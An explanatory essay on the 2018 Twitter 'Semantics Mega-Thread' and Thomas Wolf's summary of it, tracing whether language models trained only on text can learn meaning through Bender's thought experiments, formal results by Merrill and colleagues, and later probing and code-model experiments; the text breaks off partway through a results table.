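# Thomas Wolf's 2018 "Semantics Mega-Thread": can a language model learn meaning from text alone?

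## What was the Semantics Mega-Thread, and what did Wolf's post make of it?

The Semantics Mega-Thread was an argument among researchers on Twitter, in late July and early August 2018, about whether a program that sees only raw text can learn what the text means. Most of them worked in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. On 7 August Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company Hugging Face, summarised the argument in a post on Medium. Two years later the linguist Emily Bender, whose claim had started most of it, presented her side in a paper with Alexander Koller, using a thought experiment about an octopus.

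*Form* is the observable side of language, such as the characters of a text, without anything that shows what they refer to. *Meaning* is what a form conveys, though the participants never agreed on one definition, which probably explains some of their disagreement. A *language model* is a system that learns to predict text, typically the next word given the words before it. A *text-only model* is a language model that learns only from raw text, without images, human ratings, or feedback from running code.

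### Wolf and the language models of 2018

Before moving into NLP, Wolf took a doctorate in statistical and quantum physics in Paris and then, as he recounts in Panathenea's *Thomas Wolf*, spent five years as a patent attorney. At the time of his post, Hugging Face made a chatbot for teenagers. In a July 2018 press release, PR Newswire's *Hugging Face's artificial intelligence wants to become your artificial BFF*, the company claimed to handle over a million messages a day. Contrary Research's history of the company dates a key turning point to late 2018, some months after Wolf's post, when Google released the language model BERT.

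Wolf was not a neutral reporter and did not pretend to be. In May 2018 he and his two co-founders had presented their own language model in *Continuous Learning in a Hierarchical Multiscale Neural Network* (Wolf, Chaumond and Delangue, 2018), where they wrote that good sequence predictors have to encode "some form of memory or causal model of the world". Anyone who believes that will be inclined to think prediction can teach a model something about meaning.

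Until about 2017, researchers usually learned a vector (a list of numbers) for each word from a large body of text, then trained the rest of the network from scratch for each task. In 2018 several groups trained the whole network on next-word prediction before training it for specific tasks, which gave the debate new evidence. Sebastian Ruder, an NLP researcher who had helped develop one of these systems, called the change a watershed in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018). In the same essay he called language modelling only a proxy for true understanding, and thought most common-sense knowledge was hard to learn from text alone.

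Wolf's post links to two results. The first is OpenAI's original GPT. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a network on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then adjusted it with labelled examples for each task, which is called fine-tuning. It beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. On the Story Cloze Test, where the system picks the right ending for a short story from two candidates, it scored 86.5%, against 77.6% for the previous best. It did worse on a small dataset for *textual entailment*, where one sentence entails another if its truth guarantees the other or would lead a reader to infer it. It scored 56% there, against 61.7% for an older system. All these scores come after fine-tuning, so they show that training on raw text is very good preparation for learning from labels, but not what the network learned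 from the text alone.

The other result bears more directly on the thread. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) used language models without any labelled examples to answer questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge. One question describes a trophy that won't go into a suitcase "because it is too big", and asks which of the two is too big. They replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chose the version the model scored as more probable. The scoring method that worked best on this test measured only the probability of the final words ("is too big"), given everything up to and including the substituted noun.

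The method answered 63.7% of 273 questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for the previous best and 50% for random guessing. Trinh and Le also checked which words most influenced the choice. In 97 of 133 questions, the top two included the word that decides the answer, like "big" in the example. They took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", which is a generous description because the system got more than a third of the two-way choices wrong. The 63.7% came from combining 14 models, four of which were trained on web documents selected for their overlap with the test questions (though without the answers). The other ten together reached 61.5%.

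So in August 2018 it was fair to say that text-only models had learned something, but not much. Scores rose quickly afterwards. In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), the NLP researcher Julian Michael pointed to systems that scored above 90% on Winograd questions, but he still doubted that they had a general understanding of language.

### How the argument began

Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, triggered the thread by asking on Twitter whether *sentence embeddings* are "meaning representations", remarking that most of the work he had seen was about syntax. A sentence embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a whole sentence so that other software can work with numbers instead of words. Andreas's tweet was itself a reply to Bender and to an account called @_shrdlu_, and Michael traces the discussion back to a blog post and a response to it.

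Andreas's remark about syntax was roughly right for the time. Ruder's *ACL 2018 Highlights* reports on the July meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Melbourne, where researchers presented many papers on what these vectors contain. One group tested embeddings for properties such as sentence length and sensitivity to word order. Another did look at meaning, and found that two well-known kinds of embedding could distinguish a negated sentence from a synonymous one.

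Bender answered by asking what task the network had learned the embedding on, and added: "If it's language modeling, that's *not* a representation of meaning." Later in the thread she made a stronger claim: "If all the learner gets is text the learner cannot learn meaning."

The first claim is only about the vectors that one training task produces, and it leaves open what vectors from another task might capture. The second covers every possible learner, however clever it is and however much text it has. No number of failed models could establish that kind of impossibility, so the second claim needs an argument from principle. Most of what followed was an attempt either to supply that argument or to find a flaw in it.

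Bender had made the same case days earlier, at a workshop in Melbourne on 19 July. Ruder reports that she told the audience nobody could learn the sentence structure or meaning of a wholly unfamiliar language from a huge corpus without some prior knowledge. In her slides, *How to make ends meet* (Bender, 2018), she argued that general-purpose language understanding needs a system that maps between strings and linguistic meanings, "something like a grammar". In the thread, she made the point with two thought experiments, one about a library of Thai books and one about Java code.

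Most of the people who answered Bender built the kind of systems in question. Matt Gardner was a co-author of ELMo, one of the new pretrained language models. Sam Bowman, who had led the work on a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs for entailment, proposed entailment as a way to get at meaning with very little beyond text. Yoav Goldberg, who studied what neural networks store in their internal vectors, pressed Bender on what a learner could infer from seeing two sentences in the same contexts. The handles of Tal Linzen, Graham Neubig and Grzegorz Chrupała also appear on the replies.

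### What Wolf published

Twitter lets anyone reply to any tweet, so a discussion there grows as a tree. Wolf liked this because people could return to the most promising point when a branch stalled, but it also made the discussion almost unreadable afterwards. He therefore offered a written summary, an interactive view for browsing the tree of tweets, and a map with comments marking the main points. He warned that the map and summary were "selective/biased by my personal interests and familiarity with the topics discussed", and asked readers who found a mistake to go back to the tweets and write to him.

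The warning is worth taking at face value, because Wolf chose which tweets to reproduce and the debate is now remembered under his headings.

Before turning to the debate, Wolf gives computer science readers what he calls a crash course on meaning. He notes that meaning has semantic, pragmatic, cognitive and social aspects, but he focuses on the meanings of words and how they combine, which he thinks was the thread's main subject. His definition of meaning is broader, though, and includes any information a sender "intends to convey, or does convey" to someone else.

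That definition combines at least two. Suppose a waiter says at ten to nine that the kitchen closes at nine. The sentence has a standing meaning, about a kitchen and a time, that doesn't depend on who says it. The waiter also wants to get across that the guests should order now, which is the *communicative intent*. Bender had warned in Melbourne against conflating the two. In the abstract of *100 Things You Always Wanted to Know about Semantics & Pragmatics*, a tutorial that Wolf recommends to his readers, she describes language as something people use to express and understand communicative intents. Wolf knows the difference, and gives the example of someone protesting that they didn't mean it literally. But his definition starts from what the sender intends, while his worked example is entirely about standing meaning, and a model might do well on one and badly on the other.

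### From a question to the number 7

Wolf says that strings of text already represent meaning, but he gives practical reasons for wanting another representation. A system that has to act on what people tell it must connect their words to a store of facts and combine those facts to reach new ones. Raw text is awkward for both tasks. It is also ambiguous, whereas a good representation would give each statement one meaning and still be rich enough to express everything people talk about.

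One solution is a *logical form*, an unambiguous formal expression of a sentence's meaning that a program can evaluate against a database or some other model of the world. Wolf borrows his example from the computer scientist Percy Liang. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) shows how to build the logical form of the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" from its pieces.

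| Words | Logical form | Value |
|---|---|---|
| prime | primes | {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, …} |
| less than 10 | (−∞, 10) | all numbers below 10 |
| prime less than 10 | primes ∩ (−∞, 10) | {2, 3, 5, 7} |
| largest prime less than 10 | max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)) | 7 |

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the numbers that belong to both sets. *Semantic parsing* turns the first column into the second. Liang calls the step from the second column to the third *execution*, and it requires a context, in this case knowledge of which numbers are prime. Wolf describes this second step as the problem of *grounding*, the connection between expressions and something outside language. The first step doesn't require the second. As Liang points out, a person can understand the question without working out the answer.

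Parsing also depends on evaluation. In the tradition of formal semantics that Liang follows, "primes" in the second column is a symbol with no meaning until something evaluates it. A program that could only parse would turn one string of symbols into another, tidier string. Whether it would then know what the question means is very close to what people in the thread were arguing about.

Such a parser also has to learn that "largest" goes with max. Liang deliberately includes a wrong rule in his toy grammar that pairs "largest" with min, which would produce the answer 2. The parser learns weights for the rules from examples, each containing an utterance, a context and the correct action. In his illustration, a weight of +1 on the right rule and −1 on the wrong one gives the correct reading a probability of about 0.88. A text-only model gets only the utterances. Its training text may well include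 the sentence "the largest prime less than ten is seven", but nothing marks that sentence as the correct result of a computation.

### The two axes

Wolf sorts the debate along two axes. One axis is what a model might learn, and it covers two contrasts. The first contrast is between meaning and similarity in meaning. A model could learn that "oboe" and "bassoon" appear in the same kinds of sentence, and so treat them alike, without any idea of what either one is. Wolf adds that learning similarity would still be very useful for transferring what a model has learned to new tasks, and the GPT results support him.

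The other contrast is between grounded and lexical meaning. Wolf uses "grounded meaning" for the meaning of an expression as a state of the world. He uses "lexical" for the way the parts of an expression combine, as they do in the logical form above, which can mislead because linguists normally use the word for the meanings of individual words. Filling in the second column of the table requires lexical meaning in his sense, and filling in the third requires grounded meaning. Someone could consistently believe that a model can learn lexical meaning from text alone but can never learn grounded meaning that way.

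The second axis is *how* a model might learn, and the least one would have to add if raw text is not enough. Wolf mentions supervision from logical forms, which people must write by hand, and from textual entailment, which stays closer to ordinary text. Designers could instead keep the same data and give the model an *inductive bias*, meaning built-in assumptions that make it prefer some generalisations over others. Gardner favoured this approach, with a model explicitly designed to track the state of the world and then trained on next-word prediction.

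Asking how much supervision a model needs on top of text accepts Bender's claim that text alone is not enough. The inductive-bias proposal seems to avoid that claim, but whether it does depends on how one reads "all the learner gets". If the designers build in the assumption that texts describe objects that persist and change, the learner has arguably got that assumption from them rather than from the text.

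### Searle's room, and what stayed open

Participants kept bringing up the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, Searle imagines himself in a room, following a program for answering Chinese characters that people slip under the door. He understands no Chinese, yet his replies convince those outside that a Chinese speaker is inside. He concludes that running a program can make a computer appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding.

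Wolf distinguished the thread's question from Searle's in a note at the end of his post. Searle, he wrote, was asking whether a computer has a mind or consciousness, while the people in the thread were asking the "less philosophical" question of whether anyone can extract a representation of meaning from form alone. The distinction is sound, and Michael drew much the same one in 2020. Searle assumes a program that gives perfect answers, whereas the people in the thread wanted to know whether a learner with only text could ever arrive at such a program.

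Jeremy Howard, who had built a pretrained language model with Ruder, objected to Wolf's account of Searle. According to Wolf's brief report, Howard held that the Chinese Room goes well beyond whether machines can have minds, to understanding itself and to qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Howard seems right about understanding, at least, since Searle's conclusion is explicitly about understanding language. Wolf's distinction still holds, because it depends on how the program comes about.

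Wolf felt that the main question was still open, and he phrased it as whether a model can learn some aspects of lexical meaning from raw text alone. This is a much weaker question than the one the thread began with. Bender had said that a text-only learner cannot learn meaning. If such a learner could work out how some expressions combine, the answer to Wolf's question would be yes, but Bender could reply that it had learned structure and still lacked meaning.

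That same month, Ruder called Wolf's overview excellent in his newsletter, *Learning Meaning in NLP, Recurrence in NNs, Q&A with Yoshua Bengio* (2018), and agreed with Gardner that language modelling gives "a non-zero signal for learning meaning". He thought models would need more explicit inductive biases to capture a fuller notion of meaning. This middle position was reasonable on the evidence of 2018, though "non-zero" is hard to test and leaves open how much meaning larger models could learn from more text.

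He also raised a difficulty for the view that meaning comes entirely from grounding. Words like "if", "and" and "no" don't refer to anything you could point at. Children still learn them, and Ruder relayed several competing theories of how, from innate logical concepts to the social acts that these words perform.

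## Could anyone learn Thai from Thai books, or learn to run Java from source code alone?

Bender used two thought experiments to argue that no learner could get meaning from text alone. In the first, a person who knows no Thai gets a library of all Thai literature, without translations, and Bender predicts that "you won't learn it from that". In the second, a neural network gets all the well-formed code ever written in Java, a programming language, and then has to execute some of it, which means carrying out its instructions to get a result. The network's data contains "only the surface form of the code", with no examples of programs running.

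### The library

Bender returned to the library in a 2023 essay, *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*. The reader now has unlimited time and every book in the building, except those with illustrations or any writing that isn't Thai. The reader gets meals but has nobody to talk to. Bender had already put the problem to many people, and she answers their suggestions in the essay. Much of the essay reappears in a 2025 blog post, *Trip to the library*.

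| Suggestion | Bender's reply |
|---|---|
| Find an illustrated encyclopedia | She has removed it |
| Find scientific articles that contain English words | She has removed those too |
| List the most frequent strings and treat them as words like "and" or "the" | Thai puts no spaces between words, the idea relies on knowledge from outside the library, and such words reveal little about content |
| Find a translation of a book you already know | This brings in outside information |
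| Look for strings that are typical of one section of the library | This sorts the vocabulary by topic, but doesn't reveal what any word means |

Bender grants that the reader could get very good at recognising plausible Thai, and might even write something a Thai speaker could understand. In her slides for a 2023 lecture, *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, she concluded that only strategies that bring in external information work.

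That conclusion is hard to refute, partly because of how it classifies the suggested strategies. If the books number their pages in Thai digits, a patient reader could work out the digits, and then perhaps the words for "plus" and "equals" from a school arithmetic book. Bender could correctly reply that the reader already knew that books have numbered pages. But any strategy that works will rest on some assumption the reader already had, and if that disqualifies it, no result could count against her.

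The experiment also leads people to judge a machine by what they could do themselves. No human can track how every Thai string relates to every other across millions of pages, but a large network can do something close to this. A human's failure therefore doesn't show that a network would fail, even though the human starts out knowing about books, food and families and the network doesn't. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, answered that the amount of text makes no difference. That follows if text contains no information about meaning, which is the point in dispute.

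A commenter on *Trip to the library* says that a language model would have a good chance of answering questions about the Thai books, while the human reader would have none. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because developers train today's models on Thai alongside English and translations between the two, and Bender removed the English and the translations from the library.

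### Java without outputs

Java is the better test because a program's output is either right or wrong, while it is hard to say exactly when someone knows Thai. Bender and Koller define meaning in natural language as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. For a Java program, it is the function from inputs to outputs. Their network trains for as long as anyone likes on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. It gets no sample inputs or outputs, and no compiler, the tool that translates source code into something a machine can run. They agree that asking it to run a program after that is ridiculous and "patently unfair", but they are interested in what the training data lacks that makes it unfair.

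Gardner had pointed out in the thread that code is full of function calls, but a call shows only the type of value it returns. From the line `int total = add(2, 3);` a learner can tell that `add` returns a whole number, but not that the number is 5. Gardner argued that a model has to see either execution itself or some indirect result of it to learn execution, and that code without tests provides neither.

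Wolf compared such code to a text of only commands, with no descriptions. He thought descriptions matter because a learner can check its picture of the world against them. For example, a story about a dropped glass usually mentions the pieces, but a recipe doesn't describe how the cake turned out. He concluded that meaning seems harder to learn from code than from ordinary text.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, expect the reverse, that natural language should if anything be harder to understand than code. What an English sentence refers to often depends on things outside the text, and speakers have incomplete beliefs about the world. Both views could be right, because Wolf was thinking about how much evidence a text offers, and Merrill and colleagues about how much there is to learn.

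Gardner may have conceded too much, though. Nobody could learn Java from a random sample of grammatical programs, because the sample would look the same if `+` meant multiplication. But Bender's network gets code that people have written, and people write code because of what it does. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael points out that programmers pick items out of an array (a numbered list) by their position, and that in working code the position nearly always lies within the array's length. He suggests that a model could use this and similar constraints to reverse-engineer arithmetic on whole numbers. It would need the modest assumption that most programs work.

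### The unit-test reply

Programmers also leave more direct clues in *unit tests*, short pieces of code that check whether other pieces work. A unit test usually does this with an *assertion*, a statement that two expressions have the same value, such as `assertEquals(add(2, 3), 5)`. GitHub is full of unit tests, so the training data in the Java experiment contains sample inputs and outputs, although Bender and Koller meant to exclude them.

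Bender and Koller raise this objection themselves and accept most of it. They write that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from the tests, but that its developer would first have to give it "the ability to identify and interpret unit tests". Such a learner would have partial grounding as well as form.

Michael denies that the developer has to supply anything of the kind. Suppose a model has to predict what follows `assertEquals(f(x), ` in a file. The right continuation is usually the value of `f` at `x`, so predicting it reliably amounts to evaluating the function. The model has to learn that the answer depends on `f` and `x` and hardly at all on the rest of the file, but learning such dependencies is a large part of learning to predict text anyway.

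His own worry is that programmers choose what to test. If their choices follow a pattern, a model may be unable to distinguish that pattern from the behaviour of the language. For instance, if programmers mostly test their functions on zero, one and the empty list, a model could handle those cases well and others badly.

Michael seems right on the narrow point that a language model learns from a test in the same way as from any other line of code. Bender can still fall back on the version Gardner had in mind, which leaves out tests. But then the network no longer gets all the Java code ever written, and somebody has to decide which other traces of execution to delete, such as the expected results that programmers often write in comments.

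### What assertions can teach in principle

Merrill and three colleagues asked whether assertions would be enough even under ideal conditions. One of those colleagues was Yoav Goldberg, who had argued with Bender in the thread. They replace the body of code with an imaginary device called an *assertion oracle*. A learner can ask it whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the surrounding text. The value of expression e in context κ is written ⟦e | κ⟧. Asked about e and e′ in κ, the oracle returns 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise. This gives the learner far more information than real code would, because it can ask about any pair of expressions.

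The criterion for success is *emulation*. The learner uses the oracle to compute a representation of each expression. A second program, which has no access to the oracle, takes two of these representations and a context, and must always correctly determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The same learner and second program must also work for every language in a given class, since the learner has no advance information about which language it will get.

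Whether this is possible depends on the class of language. A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are strongly transparent because 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. Python isn't, because `x + 6` has the value 8 after `x = 2` but 9 after `x = 3`.

For strongly transparent languages, emulation always succeeds (Theorem 1). The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each has the same value as the target expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the order as the target's representation. The search must end because it eventually reaches the target itself. In the language of sums, 2+6, 4+4 and 8 all match the string "8" first, so they get the same representation, while expressions with different values get different ones.

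This method is impractically slow. With 100 possible characters, an expression of ten characters could take about 10²⁰ questions. The learner also finds out only which expressions are equal, not that "8" has anything to do with eight apples. That is enough for Bender's Java test, where the correct output is itself a string, but it wouldn't be enough for Thai.

Without strong transparency, the learner can fail (Theorem 2). Merrill and colleagues prove this with a class of tiny languages called LEQ. Each language contains programs like this one:

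```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

It also contains a second version of each program, which ends in `print(True)` instead. In each program, a particular number replaces `n`. `M` has the same value m in all the programs of one language, either a whole number or infinity, but no program reveals it. The languages in LEQ therefore consist of the same strings and differ only in m. Merrill and colleagues compare m to a cryptographic key, because anyone who knows it can easily run every program.

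The task is to decide, for any n, whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`. If m is infinite and the learner asks the oracle about n = 1, 5 and 20, the answer is yes each time, but it would also be yes if m were 21.

| n | Value of `leq()` if m = 21 | Value of `leq()` if m = ∞ | Did the learner ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Yes |
| 5 | True | True | Yes |
| 20 | True | True | Yes |
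| 25 | False | True | No |

Because the answers match, the learner computes the same representations in both languages. The second program has only these representations to work from, so it gives the same verdict about n = 25 in both languages, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because for any finite set of numbers the learner tries, there is a language whose m is one more than the largest of them, and it gives the same answers as the language where m is infinite.

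This example relies heavily on m being allowed to be infinite. If m were always finite, the learner could keep trying larger values of n until the answer changed. But Merrill and colleagues also mention a variant in which `M` is a finite list and the program checks whether n is on it, and there too the learner never knows when it has tried enough values of n.

Merrill and colleagues present the result as strengthening Bender and Koller's case that assertions may not be enough, while making clear that they have proved nothing about natural languages. The result depends on a very strict standard, under which a single wrong verdict on any program counts as failure. People who understand a language make mistakes in it all the time, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that later work should allow for errors. The impossibility result also no longer holds if the size of the context, and therefore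 n, is limited. If n never exceeds a million, the learner can use binary search, halving the remaining range with each question, to find the point where the answers change in about 20 questions.

A more serious problem with using the theorem to support Bender's side is that the same proof applies to a learner that can run these programs. If it runs them with n = 1, 5 and 20, it gets `True` three times and is no closer to telling 21 from infinity, even though it has just the kind of evidence that Bender and Koller find missing from raw code. So the theorem shows how little any finite set of observations can rule out, and gives no reason to think that learning from reading code is worse than learning from running it.

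### Models trained on programs

Researchers have since trained models on programs and studied what the models learned. The relevance of such an experiment to Bender's claim depends on whether the training data included the programs' inputs and outputs.

It did in Jin and Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They used a version of Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid, with five instructions for moving, turning left or right, and putting down or picking up markers. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Before each program they placed five pairs of grids, written as text, showing the robot's world before and after the program ran. Then they trained a language model from scratch to predict the next token (the unit of text the model works with).

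Halfway through training, only about 10% of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids were correct. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied and closer in form to the real ones, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, it rose to 92.4%. The test included tasks that required programs shorter than any in the training data, so the model can't simply have been repeating programs from that data.

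The training text never showed the grid partway through a program. To test whether the model tracked it anyway, Jin and Rinard trained *probes*, small classifiers that used the model's internal vectors to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The middle-sized of their three probes scored 79.1%.

That proves little by itself, because the vectors might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to run them. Jin and Rinard therefore kept the vectors but changed what the instructions meant, so that "turn right", for instance, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to find where the robot would have gone under the new rules. If the vectors held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones, but the middle-sized probe scored just 66.7%. The gap was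 smaller with the largest probe, which scored 82.3% under the original rules and 76.1% under the new ones. This is decent evidence that the model represented something of what the programs do, though a probe with enough capacity can evidently close much of the gap.

Since the model saw inputs and outputs, the experiment doesn't test Bender's claim about pure form. It does count against the limit that Bender and Koller put on their concession. As Jin and Rinard point out, the model had no built-in ability to recognise the grids as inputs and outputs, and it learned to use them from next-token prediction alone. The result carries over less easily to natural language, because the training text includes the grids that Karel programs are about, while most of what Thai books describe is outside the text.

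More recent projects put even more of the execution into the data. *CWM* (2025), a report by a team at Meta, describes the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. The team starts from a view close to Gardner's, that treating code like any other text is not enough because a programmer has to know what code does as well as what it looks like. They trained the model on *execution traces* from more than 120 million Python functions. A trace records the values of a program's variables line by line. In one example, `y` starts at 1 and the program repeats `y += y * i` for i = 0, 1 and 2, so a full trace would show `y` as 1 after the first step, 2 after the second and 6 after the third.

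The finished model scored 94.3% on the output half of CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a function's result for a given input. The team also cites *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), by Jordi Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, as evidence that training on traces improves how well models write and understand code in general.

Both projects trained their models on execution itself, so their success is not evidence against Bender. It fits Gardner's point about needing to see execution or its results. But the fact that traces help doesn't show how far a model could get without them, and the Code World Model's score also reflects later training on coding and mathematics problems.

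None of these projects ran Gardner's version of the experiment, which would require deleting every test and recorded output from a large body of code, training a model on what remains, and asking it to execute new programs. Correct results would show that Bender was wrong about Java, but incorrect results would leave the question open.

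## How much meaning could next-word prediction recover?

Goldberg wrote in the thread that a "perfect LM entails solving not only all of language but also all of AI". For instance, a model has to multiply to predict how a careful writer would continue "317 times 482 is", and it has to do mathematics to predict the end of a new proof. Wolf similarly thought a human-level language model would need a human-like notion of meaning and of the state of the world.

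But Goldberg was describing a finished model, regardless of how it was built. Bender could accept the remark and still maintain that nobody will get such a model by training on raw text. Wolf was more interested in whether that training could work. For it to work, text has to contain evidence about meaning, and a learner has to be able to extract that evidence from a finite amount of text.

### Who ate the cake?

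Wolf ended his summary with an exchange that he thought represented the participants' positions. Bender granted that a text-only learner could work out some of the ways words group into phrases, but she asked how it would discover that active and passive sentences are equivalent, or that "gave Kim a book" matches "gave a book to Kim". She argued that without such patterns, the learner has no *predicate-argument structure*, the record of who did what to whom. For example, Kim is the eater and the cake is the food in both "Kim ate the cake" and "The cake was eaten by Kim", although the nouns have swapped places. Bender posed this as a challenge rather than a proof, and a learner could be tested on it.

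Gardner answered that the learner might see "She thought it was yummy" after both versions. He admitted that learning the equivalence this way would be a stretch, but thought it "not a priori impossible". A single shared follow-up is weak evidence of equivalence, since the same words could also follow "Kim tasted the cake".

Bender replied that she couldn't see how the follow-up would help a learner that didn't already have the structure. To use "she" and "it" as clues, the learner has to know that "she" is the eater and "it" is the food, which is what the learner has to work out in the first place. This is a good objection to a learner that interprets follow-ups one at a time, but a much weaker one to a learner that compares millions of them without interpreting any.

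Goldberg described a learner of the second kind. If two sentences appear in exactly the same contexts, he wrote, the learner could assume that they mean the same thing, and it would also see "Kim" and "cake" in different positions. It could then infer that the noun before "ate" has the same role as the noun after "by". He added that case endings would make this harder, presumably because a noun's form then changes with its role, so the learner must first discover that the different forms belong to the same noun.

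Real contexts are never identical, though. Writers tend to choose the passive when the cake is already the topic, so the active and passive versions follow different sentences. A learner that matched up the roles would still not know which role was the eater's. Other sentences would help, since the nouns that come before "ate" also appear as subjects of "got hungry" and "fell asleep", and "cake" doesn't. Bender could fairly say that this adds structure but still no connection to eating.

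Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested the active–passive link with a made-up verb, "blorked". In their first experiment, the verb's subjects were always white things and its objects always red things. No English verb works like that, so people and models couldn't rely on the meaning of a familiar one. They learned the pattern from active sentences only and then had to place the nouns in passive ones. Forty people who had mastered the active sentences did about as well on the passives, but all the models did worse on the passives than on the actives. When the subjects were humans and the objects were drinks, so that "blorked" could be read as "sipped", some of the models succeeded, including BERT.

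Wilson and Frank conclude that the models generalise by analogy with verbs of similar meaning, while people can also use an abstract rule about form. If that is right, Goldberg's kind of learning works for verbs that appear with familiar words, but it doesn't give these models the general equivalence that Bender asked for. The largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and far larger ones might do better. The result is also odd if language models only manipulate form, because they did badly when they had only form to go on.

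### Entailment without grounding

Bowman thought one could build a satisfying semantics from entailments alone, with no grounding. On this view, someone knows what "I have two cats" means if they know what follows from it, such as "I have a cat", and what doesn't, such as "I have a dog". He suspected that a learner could acquire this semantics almost entirely from raw text, through something like language modelling plus a little guidance about what entailment is, "but not how any particular language works". He didn't expect anyone to manage it soon. He called the question of whether the result would count as semantics a "category fight".

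Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) formalized the idea in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so x entails y if y is true in every world where x is true. A language model has access only to what speakers write, not to these worlds, and Merrill and colleagues ask whether entailments can be inferred from the probabilities of texts.

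The analysis begins with an unrealistically simple speaker, who is equally likely to say any sentence they believe. Then sentence x entails sentence y exactly when p(x, y) = p(x, x), which means that after saying x the speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x. Suppose a speaker with two cats believes 50 sentences. The chance of "I have two cats" followed by "I have a cat" is 1/50 × 1/50, and so is the chance of saying "I have two cats" twice. A speaker with one cat says neither pair, so the two probabilities stay equal however many speakers contribute to the text. If the second sentence is "I have a dog" instead, the probabilities differ, because some people with two cats have no dog.

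Real people don't choose sentences at random, so the main theorem is about *Gricean* speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against its cost, such as its length. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The right-hand side compares repeating y with stopping. Neither tells the listener anything new, so the ratio depends only on what it costs to say y. If y does no better than that after x, it must be just as uninformative there, which means that x already entailed it. The authors later added an erratum, because the formula can also give a false positive for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

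The theorem is a serious problem for the view that text contains no information about meaning. Speakers know what their sentences mean, and that knowledge affects what they consider worth saying. But someone still has to apply the formula, which is roughly the guidance Bowman wanted to add. Entailment also depends only on which sets of worlds contain which others, so a learner could know every entailment in English without knowing what any of those worlds is like. It would have much of what Wolf calls lexical meaning, but no grounded meaning.

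It would also need an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that models at the time would do this well enough. The formula needs the probability of someone saying y twice in a row, and people rarely do that, so training does little to make a model's estimate accurate.

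In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment, and five sets built around particular constructions. The score separated entailed pairs from the others well above chance, and better models generally separated them better. But on all four large collections, the models gave entailed sentences higher scores than the rest. This is the opposite of the pattern the theory predicts, in which speakers avoid saying what they have already implied.

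To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that follow from the five before them. They estimated that a speaker who avoids redundancy would produce one less than once in ten thousand sentences. The actual rate ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. People repeat themselves for emphasis and to sum up. For example, a Yelp reviewer complains at length about some oysters and then adds that they were disappointing. Merrill and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process and so more worth stating, but this doesn't fully explain why sentences with "and" and "or" still followed the original theory.

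The 2024 result shows that real models pick up something related to entailment. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because the effect ran opposite to the theorem's prediction and the reversed test was chosen after seeing the data. Shared vocabulary could also explain part of the effect, since a sentence that follows from another often reuses its words. One of the constructed sets partly controls for this. After "Olivia saw Mia", the reversed test tended to favor "Mia was seen" over "Olivia was seen", although both reuse a name. But the right answer there always uses the name that came last, so a bias toward recent names could also explain the result.

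### Keeping track of the world

Gardner preferred to build a representation of the state of the world into the model's design, and Wolf's example is the Entity Language Model. It starts with an ordinary recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. It adds a separate vector for each person or thing in the text, updates these vectors as it reads, and uses them to predict later words. In a story about Ann and a key, Ann and the key would each have their own vector.

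Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such states in models not designed to have them. Andreas's tweet had set off the thread. They took BART and T5, networks that learn by restoring damaged text, and trained them further on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers (Alchemy) and on transcripts from simple text adventure games (TextWorld). They then used a probe to read the final state of each thing from the model's vectors. The table gives the percentages the probe got right for T5, next to those for two ways of guessing without the model.

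| Method | Alchemy: whole state | Alchemy: each beaker | TextWorld: whole state | TextWorld: each thing or pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
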